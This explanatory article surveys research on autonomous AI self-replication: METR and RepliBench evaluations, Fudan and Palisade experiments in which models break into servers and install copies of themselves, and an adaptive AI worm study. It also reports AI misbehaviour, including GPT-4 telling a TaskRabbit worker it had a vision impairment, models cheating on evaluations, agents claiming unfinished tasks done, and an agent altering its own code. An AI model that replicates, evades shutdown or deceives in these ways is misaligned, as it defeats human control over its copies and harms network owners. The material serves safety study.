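# Autonomous AI replication and the point at which the number of copies escapes control

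## What does it mean for the number of AI copies to escape control?

Autonomous replication is when an AI model makes working copies of itself on new computers without human help. The model has to obtain the file that contains it, find a machine powerful enough to run that file, install itself there and stay running. Researchers began publishing tests of this ability in early 2023, when the models they tested were bad at it. They worry about what a rogue copy might do, and also that successful replication would take away people's control over how many copies of a model run, which people now decide. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a suite of tests for this ability, the resulting harm may be especially hard to reverse.

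### Weights, harness, copy, instance

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The file does nothing on its own. To act as an agent, the model needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions (many researchers call this "scaffolding"). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The harness sends the model a prompt that states a goal and the types of action available. The model writes out some reasoning and then its next action, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or gets stuck.

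A copy is one complete installation of a model's weights and harness on hardware able to run them. An instance is one running agent. The two counts differ because a single installation can serve many agents at once. Copies are scarce because the chips that run them are expensive and all have owners. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) needed two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips to run one open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone may download) and a single A100 chip to run a smaller one.

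When a developer keeps its model's weights private, people decide how many copies run. The developer holds the weights, pays for the chips and can stop any process on them, so more copies run only if somebody approves the spending.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that during August it had roughly 30,000 agents running simultaneously on its main internal platform, where they did research and engineering, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. A monitor screens every action before it takes effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passing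 about 50 cases to a human.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and the 30,000 are instances, not copies. People at the company evidently read only a small fraction of what the agents do. The number is still under control because Anthropic supplied the machines and could halve the number of instances at any time. Controlling the number of agents is easier than overseeing their behaviour, because it requires only knowing where they run and being able to shut them down.

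After a developer releases a model's weights, the number of copies is still under human control, though no longer the developer's. The developer cannot know how many copies exist and cannot recall them, but each copy ordinarily runs on a machine that some person or company chose for it, pays for and can turn off.

### The threshold

The number of copies escapes control when copies both acquire computers that no human has granted them and multiply faster than people shut them down.

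The number of AI copies escapes control when the copies are outside anyone's control and are added faster than they are removed. A company that doubles its fleet every few months meets only the second condition, since it can stop buying chips. Suppose instead that a thousand copies run on machines that nobody meant them to have. If they set up 30 new copies a day while hosting companies find and close 50, they meet only the first condition, and the population shrinks and eventually dies out. If they set up 50 a day and lose 30, the population grows for as long as there are machines to take. The gap between the two rates, called the net growth rate, determines how quickly the population doubles. This rate matters much more than the headcount on a given day, so a growing population of ten copies is a worse sign than a shrinking population of ten thousand.

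A server counts as ungranted if a copy breaks into it, or if a copy rents it using a plausible name and a working card, because the cloud company has agreed to sell computing time but not to host a self-copying AI. A server that a human sponsor knowingly rents for the purpose is granted, at least until the copies rent or seize others by themselves. Air and colleagues describe two ways this could start. A person could deliberately release a self-replicating agent, as criminals already release self-spreading malware, or an agent could begin to replicate on its own initiative. The threshold is the same in both cases, since the person who launches the first copy may have no control over later ones.

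How quickly copies are shut down depends at least as much on defenders as on the model. The same model might spread freely while nobody is looking for it, then die out a month later once cloud companies know how to detect it. A laboratory test of the model alone can therefore show that it has some of the skills it needs to spread, but not that the number of copies would escape control. As Air and colleagues observe, an agent that spreads by itself has no single point of containment, so defenders have to disable every copy. A clean-up that removes 95% of the copies and then stops only delays the spread, because the remaining copies can start again.

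### A growing population need not be a brilliant one

Losing control of the number of AI copies is a different problem from the familiar one of a single system too clever for its operators to contain. A model can pose either problem without the other.

Software doesn't need general ability for the number of its copies to escape control. Computer worms have none, yet some have spread faster than administrators could clean the infected machines. The comparison with AI is limited, because an AI copy is much larger than a worm and needs far better hardware.

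The experiment by Air and colleagues offers a closer comparison. It tested whether models could break into a deliberately weak server and install a working model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that runs on one chip, succeeded in 33% of the attempts in which it did not refuse, making 16 copies of itself. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, also managed 33%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 81%. But neither GPT-5.4 nor Opus was copying itself. Their weights stay on their developers' servers and customers reach them only through a paid API, so the researchers gave them the files of an open-weight model to install instead. The test servers had one planted flaw each and no defences, so the percentages are a poor guide to the open internet. But only Qwen copied itself because of who holds each model's weights, and that difference doesn't depend on the percentages.

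A small model is also easier to replicate because each copy needs fewer chips. More machines in the world can host it, and each copy has to earn or steal less to keep running. A highly capable model with well-guarded weights and large hardware needs could fail to multiply where a mediocre one succeeds.

The harm that escaped copies could do depends heavily on their ability. The AI Security Institute puts the range from a minor annoyance, a "particularly malignant spam bot", to costly cyberattacks. Large numbers can make up for some lack of ability. Kinniment and colleagues point out that fairly crude crimes such as ransomware and blackmail could do significant damage if a large population of agents committed them. Numbers could also lead to greater ability, they write, because copies with money and computers could fine-tune themselves, write better harnesses and possibly train more advanced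 successors. A developer can test one copy today and say roughly what it can do, but it is much harder to estimate the most that thousands or millions of copies might do over years of running time. That difficulty is the main reason Kinniment and colleagues give for caring about replication.

### Who can still switch the copies off?

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses "rogue deployment" for any deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures. Its examples are an AI that hacks its data centre and runs there undetected, an AI that copies itself to unmonitored servers, and a person who steals the model and runs it elsewhere. When the concern is the number of copies, it is more useful to sort cases by who can shut the copies down, and to include a case missing from Redwood's examples, an agent that pays to use a model that someone else hosts.

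Full copies on outside machines, including the weights, are the hardest to stop. Air and colleagues note that once the transfer is complete, such a copy runs locally and has no external dependencies. Deleting the original does not affect it. Only the machine's owner, the company that hosts it and any authority that can give either of them orders can turn it off, and the next copy may have a different owner in another country. The developer cannot turn the copy off, though it may be best placed to recognise its own model.

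A person who steals a model's weights and runs them on his own machines creates a grave security problem, but he can still shut the copies down. Their number escapes control only if they spread to machines he did not give them. Open-weight models can be copied without theft. In a minority of successful runs, the agents tested by Air and colleagues downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, even though they could have copied them from the machine at hand. The researchers had not suggested this.

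An agent can also spread without copying any model weights. It copies its prompt and code to a new server and keeps renting the model from a provider through an API. Strictly speaking, this multiplies instances, not copies, because the weights stay with the provider. The provider can therefore stop every agent that depends on it by closing their accounts, wherever their code runs, but it first has to distinguish those accounts from those of legitimate customers. The agents could also move to another provider or install an open-weight model. Installing an open-weight model would make them full copies on outside machines, which the original provider could not stop by closing accounts.

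In the reverse case, unsanctioned instances run inside a developer's own data centre, and the developer does not know how many there are but can still control the number. It owns the chips and can cut their power, and the number of instances cannot exceed what those chips can run. But a few dozen extra agents would be a small addition to a fleet of 30,000, and a monitor on the official platform would not detect agents running elsewhere in the building. The situation becomes much more dangerous if the hidden instances can access the model's weights and send them outside the data centre.

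### Where the idea came from

Autonomous replication drew wide attention with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, describes how the company gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, early access to several versions to assess the risk of power-seeking. ARC assessed one form of it, the ability to replicate autonomously and acquire resources. ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR, whose *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* is dated 17 March 2023.

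The team wrapped GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, starting on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a model provider, could make more money, set up further copies and become more robust. The original test therefore involved an agent that rented access to its model, not one that stole GPT-4's weights. The tasks included installing an open-source model on a new server, hiding traces, and hiring people online for small jobs. Once, when a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for casual labour, asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment.

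ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replication. However, it could not fine-tune them, and it did not have access to the final model, which was better in some relevant respects. OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the final model.

By the end of 2023 the team had a name for what it was looking for: "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can, by itself,

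- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer off the list, because weights can leak or be stolen and they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk afterwards. They tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks, all of which they thought were easier than ARA. When an agent refused, a human overseer edited out the refusal, because the aim was to measure capability (whether a model can do something if it tries) and not propensity (whether it tries). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from capable of ARA, but added that the tests gave little assurance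 about the next generation of models.

Developers then adopted the idea in their safety policies, though Air and colleagues recount that it has since become less prominent there. The AI Security Institute later drew up its own list of abilities, which restored escape. A model has to obtain its weights, deploy itself onto new computers, acquire the money or computing power to run there, and persist, which means keeping control of those machines and evading a return to human control for extended periods. Persistence bears most directly on the speed of shutdown, and ARA includes only adaptation in its place. Because the Institute tests the four abilities separately, it concludes only that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, while one that passes every task might still fail when it has to combine them.

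## What have tests of the separate skills found?

Most of what researchers know about autonomous replication comes from component tests, which each check one skill it requires, such as setting up a server or copying model weights to another machine. In 2023, models failed nearly all of the harder tests. By the summer of 2025, the best models had success rates above 60% on the UK government's set of tests, though they were still weak at installing working copies on new machines and keeping them running.

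### METR's twelve tasks

The December 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how such tests work and why their results are hard to interpret. Each of its four agents combined a language model with one of three harnesses. Two agents ran on the released GPT-4, one on a pre-release version of it, and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The simplest harness let the model run commands and write down its reasoning. The others also let it browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh instances of itself.

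Each agent attempted each of the twelve tasks once, and a human graded the run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The easiest task was finding a password in a set of files. Harder tasks included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open-weight model on a rented server, writing a new language-model agent, and making sure the agent's own harness would restart after a crash. The two hardest were phishing for a consenting student's login details and fine-tuning a model to handle longer texts, which the researchers thought were nearly as difficult as replication itself.

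The researchers gave the agents working account credentials for most tasks because agents often failed to open accounts by themselves. Without the credentials, the agents would have failed many tasks at that step, and the researchers would have learned little about the other steps.

Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found the password. The best agent also made a phone call through an online service, listed the BBC's most-read articles and looked up a figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. On the server task, the most successful agent set up a large machine and downloaded some relevant code, but never got the model running.

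The agents often had plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they rarely recovered when something went wrong. In more than half of one agent's failed tasks, it ended up repeating what had already failed. In the phishing test, an agent researched a different person with the same name as the target, then got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web page. When agents delegated work to another instance, they frequently left out account credentials it needed. The Claude agent tried to make its harness restart automatically, but the command it issued would have shut the agent down if the harness had been running on the same machine.

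Kinniment and colleagues doubted that much could be inferred from these results about the next generation of models, meaning models with roughly a hundred times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms). The tests measured four particular agents, and somebody could build a better agent from the same model by improving the harness or by fine-tuning. For example, OpenAI had fine-tuned the released GPT-4 to be more helpful and less harmful, not to replicate, and it completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version.

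A larger problem was that Kinniment and colleagues knew of no evidence that scores on such tests rise smoothly as models grow. When every agent fails eight tasks out of twelve, evaluators cannot tell from the scores whether an agent is nearly ready or years away. The researchers wanted more tasks, cheaper tests that evaluators could run more often, and tasks on which performance improves gradually enough to extrapolate.

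### From replication tasks to general autonomy

METR's later measure, the time horizon, comes much closer to meeting those criteria. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To estimate it, METR times people on most of the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard. Each new model usually changes the figure a little, so METR can draw a trend and extend it.

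METR also came to prioritize general autonomy over a replication-specific threshold, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary of METR's work. This makes the evidence on replication less direct, because the time horizon measures software work and METR's recent conclusions about replication are inferred from general skill.

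The main example is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, listed in its *Evaluation reports* under 7 August 2025. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose a risk through "rogue replication". It counted an improvement as incremental if it was no greater than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. METR uses "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire the resources they need to operate independently of humans, keep those resources and evade shutdown.

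A test can't show that a model lacks a skill if the model deliberately did badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two safeguards against this. An AI monitor reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether anything in the model's development could make the results misleading. METR thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the monitor caught many cases of cheating.

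In November 2025 METR repeated the exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, and explained its reasoning about replication more fully. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR scored 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and accepting them would have raised the estimate by about an hour. METR then extended the trend on pessimistic assumptions to get a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it raised to a ceiling of 20 hours.

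METR argued that even at that ceiling, agents would probably fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. One of its examples, a hypothetical task it had not built, was setting up a language model to run reliably through hardware failures, which is close to what an escaped copy would have to do to keep going. METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% figure. This matters because an agent needs to be reliable to replicate while fraud teams and police are looking for it. METR added that agents do worse in messy settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

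This argument is reasonable, but its last step is a judgement, because METR did not measure how long a time horizon replication requires. METR also looked only six months ahead, and that period has ended. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents now complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. The length of the tasks that agents can manage is therefore much less reassuring than it was in 2025.

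In 2026, METR relied on a narrower set of weaknesses. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and private information from the companies. It found the agents markedly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

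A rogue deployment of this kind can stay entirely on the developer's own machines, so the finding does not show that agents could copy themselves elsewhere. But it is relevant to whether copies could survive. If agents could not keep a hidden deployment running against a company trying to shut it down, they would probably also have struggled to protect copies outside the company from a determined search, although those searchers would not own the machines.

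### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took the opposite approach from METR and wrote many more tasks specific to replication. It published the result, *RepliBench*, in April 2025. The design adapts fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an accident and works backwards through everything that would have to happen first. AISI started from an agent that replicates across the internet and split this into four domains, then kept splitting until it reached pieces small enough to test. That produced 20 task families containing 86 individual tasks. (One copy of the abstract on the AI Security Institute's website gives 201 families, apparently because a footnote mark ran into the number 20.)

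AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, where it could.

| Domain | Example task | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message verification | Strong at using cloud providers' websites, choosing servers of the right size and handling cryptocurrency; every model failed a simulated identity check |
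| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server past security measures of various strengths | Success against simple security, failure against more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto new computers | Install a working copy on another machine in a network, and see whether that copy can do the same | Able to write programs that spread themselves, but weak in this domain overall |
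| Persistence | Build software, to a fixed specification, that controls a network of machines | Weak, especially at setting up robust and lasting deployments |

The headline score is pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, pass@10 equals 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A model therefore needs only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt, or about one in 15, to reach 50%.

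This measure is sensible for a safety test, which should detect an ability before it is reliable. It also suits situations where failure has no consequences and the agent can try again. It is a poor guide to how often a model would succeed on its first attempt.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, did best. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest variant of each counted. AISI concluded that the five frontier models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that they succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. It thought the full capability could soon emerge if models improved in the remaining areas or had human help.

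Newer models have scored higher. TakeOverBench, an independent website that tracks dangerous capabilities, calculated average scores from its own reading of the AI Security Institute's paper: 13% for GPT-3.5 (November 2022), 28% for GPT-4 (March 2023), 50% for GPT-4o (May 2024) and 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These averages are less authoritative than the institute's own figures, but their order is consistent with models getting better at agentic work in general.

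Models may have failed some of AISI's tests because they were unwilling to do the tasks. They sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, or noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue. Others skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Kinniment and colleagues had edited out open refusals, but an evaluator cannot easily edit out a step that a model skips without saying so. To the extent that models were unwilling, the scores understate their capability, and someone who fine-tuned a model to stop objecting might get it to perform better.

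At the identity check, most models produced forged documents too simple to deceive even a basic system. AISI expected later models to score substantially better, because image generation had advanced since the tests. So this weakness was likely to be among the first to disappear, at least in simulation.

A second benchmark, *SOCK* (September 2025), uses five tasks built on ordinary command-line tools and combines the results into a single "R-score" for replication ability. It claims to be the first benchmark of self-replication, but RepliBench came out five months earlier. *SOCK* found obstacles in retaining context and in decisions that involve several agents, which resemble the lost credentials and poor delegation of 2023. Five tasks are too few to support strong conclusions, and a single score doesn't show which skill is missing.

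### Fast progress, with a weak later half

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over two years. The best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by the summer of 2025 two frontier models had passed 60%. The 11 evaluations span all four of the benchmark's domains, so the rise does not come from a single easy domain.

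These percentages are not comparable with the earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because they are success rates on part of the benchmark. The "15 of 20" figure counts the task families in which the model had at least a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. AISI's wording suggests that the percentages are averages over all attempts. If so, 60% is the more impressive result.

General software skill rose over the same period. AISI found that the best models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that take a human at least an hour, while the best models in mid-2025 completed them more than 40% of the time. The similar rise gives some support to METR's decision to measure general autonomy, since much of replication is ordinary system administration.

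Specific tests are still useful because progress was uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best at obtaining money and computers, but struggled to install themselves on those computers and to maintain access afterwards. A general score would not have shown this difference. The 60% average doesn't show it either, because a model could reach that average by scoring 90% in two domains and 30% in the other two.

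The weakness in the later stages limits how fast the number of copies can grow. An agent that can rent a server but cannot install a lasting copy on it spends money without adding to the population. An agent that can install copies but cannot protect them will have a high removal rate, which is the share of copies that people find and shut down each day.

In the same report, AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in a row undetected. It had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model would try to replicate.

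Both statements are based on models that are now about a year old. The third-quarter figures, published without model names, appear to be AISI's latest published RepliBench results. Scores for the leading models of 2026 would be very useful, especially in the two weak domains, because METR's findings from early 2026 suggest that stealth and robustness still lagged well behind engineering skill, which had improved greatly.

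Open models also shorten the time for which results for closed models are reassuring. AISI, citing external data, put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. The gap may be wider for long agentic tasks than for mainstream benchmarks, which AISI offers as one explanation for the range. A skill that appears in a closed model will still probably appear within about a year in models that anyone can download. An agent running on one of those models does not need to steal its own weights, so one of RepliBench's four domains is largely irrelevant to it.

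### From separate skills to the whole cycle

Suppose replication takes ten steps, a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the model has about a 35% chance of completing all ten (0.9^10). To have an even chance, it would need to succeed at each step about 93% of the time.

RepliBench's threshold is far lower than that. A model with a pass@10 score of exactly 50% on each of ten steps would complete the chain about once in a thousand attempts if it could try each step up to ten times, and about twice in a trillion if it had only one try at each. A model can therefore clear the 50% mark in every task family and still almost always fail to replicate.

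If a model passes each of ten steps 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes the whole chain about 35% of the time. Component scores cannot confirm that independence. They are consistent with any completion rate from zero, if every attempt fails at exactly one step, to 90%, if the same attempts fail at every step. Success at different steps is probably correlated, because the same model attempts them all with the same tools, and that would raise the rate above 35%.

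An evaluator prepares a clean starting point for each component test. When an agent has to carry out the steps in sequence, it starts each one from whatever it left behind at the previous one, so a small early mistake can ruin a later step that it would otherwise have passed. For example, one of the 2023 agents failed to set up a model on a server because it had not saved the key it needed to log in.

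Retries make a bigger difference than correlation. If an agent can try each step twice, a step that works 90% of the time fails only 1% of the time, and the chance of completing ten such steps rises from 35% to 90%. The agents of 2023 could often identify the right steps but could not recover from a mistake. A model that detects its mistakes and tries another approach can complete a long chain without being especially reliable at any single step.

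Some failures allow no second try. The agent may shut itself down or run out of money, or it may alert somebody who closes its account. Let p again be the chance of success on one try, and let q be the chance that a failure is fatal. Each try then ends in success with probability p, in a fatal failure with probability (1 − p)q, or in a harmless failure, after which the agent tries again. The chance that it eventually gets through the step is

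p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With ten steps and a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a step (p), the agent completes the chain 35% of the time if every failure is fatal, 58% if half are, and 80% if one in five is. If no failure is fatal, it always completes the chain eventually.

The same model's chance of replicating can vary widely with how closely its server is monitored. On a neglected server, nobody notices a failed command, so q, the chance that a failure ends the attempt, is close to zero and moderate skill is enough. If a cloud company suspends accounts at the first sign of trouble, q moves towards one. A stealthier agent lowers q, so an improvement in stealth would be more worrying for replication than a similar improvement in coding.

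The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is often false. An agent stuck in a loop gains nothing by trying again. Every model in AISI's 2025 tests failed the identity check, and more attempts of the same kind would probably have failed too. An agent cannot complete the whole chain more often than it completes the hardest step, unless it can find a way around that step.

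An agent can often get around a missing skill. A human accomplice can pass an identity check for it, and an agent that cannot earn money might persuade someone to give it some, which AISI's models occasionally managed with simulated people. It is therefore risky to assume that one missing skill will prevent replication. Even AISI's cautious inference from failed tasks depends on how it divided replication into tasks, and would be weaker if that division left out a possible route.

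Agents also need a lower success rate as the number of copies grows. A single agent with one opportunity to escape would probably fail if it had a 5% chance of completing the chain. But a thousand copies that each tried once a day at that rate would add about 50 copies a day, as long as failed attempts used few resources and drew no attention.

Scores on separate skills do not show how these effects combine, because the correlation between steps, the number of fatal errors and the ability to find another route appear only when an agent attempts the steps in sequence. AISI named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future research. The experiment by Air and colleagues has since combined several of the steps on deliberately vulnerable servers.

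## Has a model carried out the whole cycle of copying itself?

A model has carried out the whole cycle, but only in laboratory tests on undefended machines. In the test that came closest to real conditions, an open-weight model broke into three servers in turn and left a working copy of itself on each. Earlier experiments did not require their agents to break in. A later one released an agent into a whole network but gave it ready-made tools for installing itself. The strength of each result as evidence depends mostly on what the experimenters had already done for the agent.

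### Copying onto a machine that is already open

The first claim came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. For *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two agents to replicate themselves on the computer they were running on. One agent used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and the other Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, both open-weight models. Each started in a folder that held its own weights and harness, and a trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five.

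Some of the failures were basic. In three trials, the Llama agent lacked the knowledge to replicate. For example, it started a dummy program in place of the running model that a copy needs. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model as the suspected cause of a network port conflict, which ended its run.

The team's follow-up in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), was broader and somewhat harder. It tested 32 open-weight models, with ten trials each. The target was now a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, though it sat on the same physical server. The agent opened it with a passkey that the researchers had put in its instructions, and the agent's folder included the script that starts its model. But the researchers left some required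 software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing.

Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in seven of ten trials, and Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Models that scored higher on general ability tests tended to do better. More than eleven can probably do it, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten trials in a row.

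Many readers thought the task was too easy to justify the first paper's title, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. In a thread of the same name on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter described the task as copying a working installation to another folder "with a bit of tinkering". Another observed that somebody could pack a language model inside an ordinary computer virus and call the result self-replicating AI. On this view, replication alone cannot be a red line, and the test should be whether the model makes the virus better at spreading or more harmful.

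A longer post on the same forum, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, also calls the task trivial. Its author points out that the agents fell short of METR's standard for autonomous replication and adaptation, since they did not earn money, buy computers or improve themselves. The author still accepts that models have plausibly shown they can copy themselves, and expects stronger ones to do it even when someone puts obstacles in their way.

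The Fudan team succeeded where OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported failure with stronger models. Pan and colleagues think the earlier evaluators had not drawn out everything their models could do. The Fudan harness makes the model plan three steps ahead and write down what it has learned, which may well have helped. But it probably helped more that the task was easier, since the Fudan agents could copy an installation that already worked, while OpenAI and DeepMind had asked their agents to install a different model.

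### Breaking in first

In a May 2026 experiment, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, made the break-in part of the task. The agent began on one machine with instructions to replicate onto a named second machine. It had to find the weakness in that machine, choose how to move the model and get the model running, without human help.

The target server had a planted flaw and no defences. It ran a web application that held login details for the whole server, which real applications rarely do. It also had the chips and disk space a copy would need.

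Each run was scored on eight milestones, four for breaking in and four for replicating. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached each milestone, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Milestone | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the web application | 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| Obtained login details | 100 | 100 | 97 | 72 | 58 |
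| Logged in to the server | 100 | 100 | 97 | 66 | 58 |
| Gained administrator rights | 100 | 100 | 97 | 64 | 58 |
| Found the model files | 97 | 100 | 97 | 26 | 56 |
| Copied the weights | 22 | 86 | 97 | 19 | 56 |
| Started the model | 11 | 70 | 94 | 19 | 33 |
| New copy answered a query | 6 | 16 | 81 | 19 | 33 |

The last row is the success rate. For Anthropic's models, it rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of its 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in none of its 85, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36, or 33%.

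Opus 4 already took full control of the server in every run, so later Claude models could improve only on the steps after the break-in. They improved first at moving the weights and then at getting the new copy to answer. AISI had found in 2025 that models were weak at installing themselves on new computers. Opus 4.6 had largely overcome that weakness on this simple target.

Qwen3.6-27B often failed earlier, at obtaining the login details. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B usually broke in, but most of its runs then failed at the handover to a sub-agent, a fresh instance that was supposed to do the copying. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers timing out or the sub-agent reaching its context limit, the amount of text a model can work with at once. They used general-purpose harnesses without tuning them for the task, so a better harness might well raise the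 success rates.

The Claude and GPT agents had to install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, not their own. Air and colleagues included them to estimate what open-weight models might do once they catch up. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both reached 33%, but GPT-5.4 had to install about 119 gigabytes of weights, while Qwen3.6-27B had to install only its own, smaller weights. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4 and from 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B.

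Counting refusals as failures lowers some of these success rates a lot. GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs, drops from 33% to 15%, while Opus 4.6 drops only from 81% to 72% and Qwen3.6-27B from 33% to 27%. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring capability, but the lower figures better indicate how often a model would copy itself if someone simply asked it to.

### Copies that make copies

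A population grows only if the new copies can replicate too. Air and colleagues tested this by launching Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, installed itself and passed on the original prompt. The new copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. Each server had a different flaw, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The three replications took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was running and could have attacked another machine.

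The copies did not have to search for their targets, because the researchers had configured each machine so that the target's name in the prompt led to the next server in the chain. This was also a single run, so it shows that an unbroken chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

In a larger set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers saved the new copy after a successful hop and used it as the starting point for many attempts at the next one. The success rate was 19% on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again without refusals. If success at each hop were independent, a chain with one attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in 900 tries.

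The targets also differed between hops, so the decline does not prove that copies get worse with each generation. At the third hop, 96% of the runs still gained administrator rights. The failures came afterwards, in launching the sub-agent, moving the weights and starting the model. A stronger model would probably fail far less often at those stages, as Opus 4.6 did on the first target.

### A worm that chooses its own way in

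For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow tested their agent on an isolated imitation of a company network. The network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, each with at least one planted weakness of a kind common in real networks. The researchers released the agent from one attacking machine and left it alone for seven days. They ran the experiment 15 times.

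On average, the agent correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a new instance of itself on 20.4 (62% of the network). (The preprint reports that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that is 23.1 as a share of 31.3. As a share of all 33 machines, it is 70%.) The longest lines of descent reached seven generations. Reaching half the network took about five days, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

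The agent sometimes altered its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers did not trust its logs. They checked each machine independently before counting it as taken over.

This experiment answers the LessWrong point about viruses better than the earlier experiments do. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they use stops it. Guan and colleagues' agent worked out a different attack for each machine. They also tested it on three extra machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. When it could read the public advisories, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. So the model contributed a great deal to the spread, even though it was a small model from 2025 that the team had not fine-tuned.

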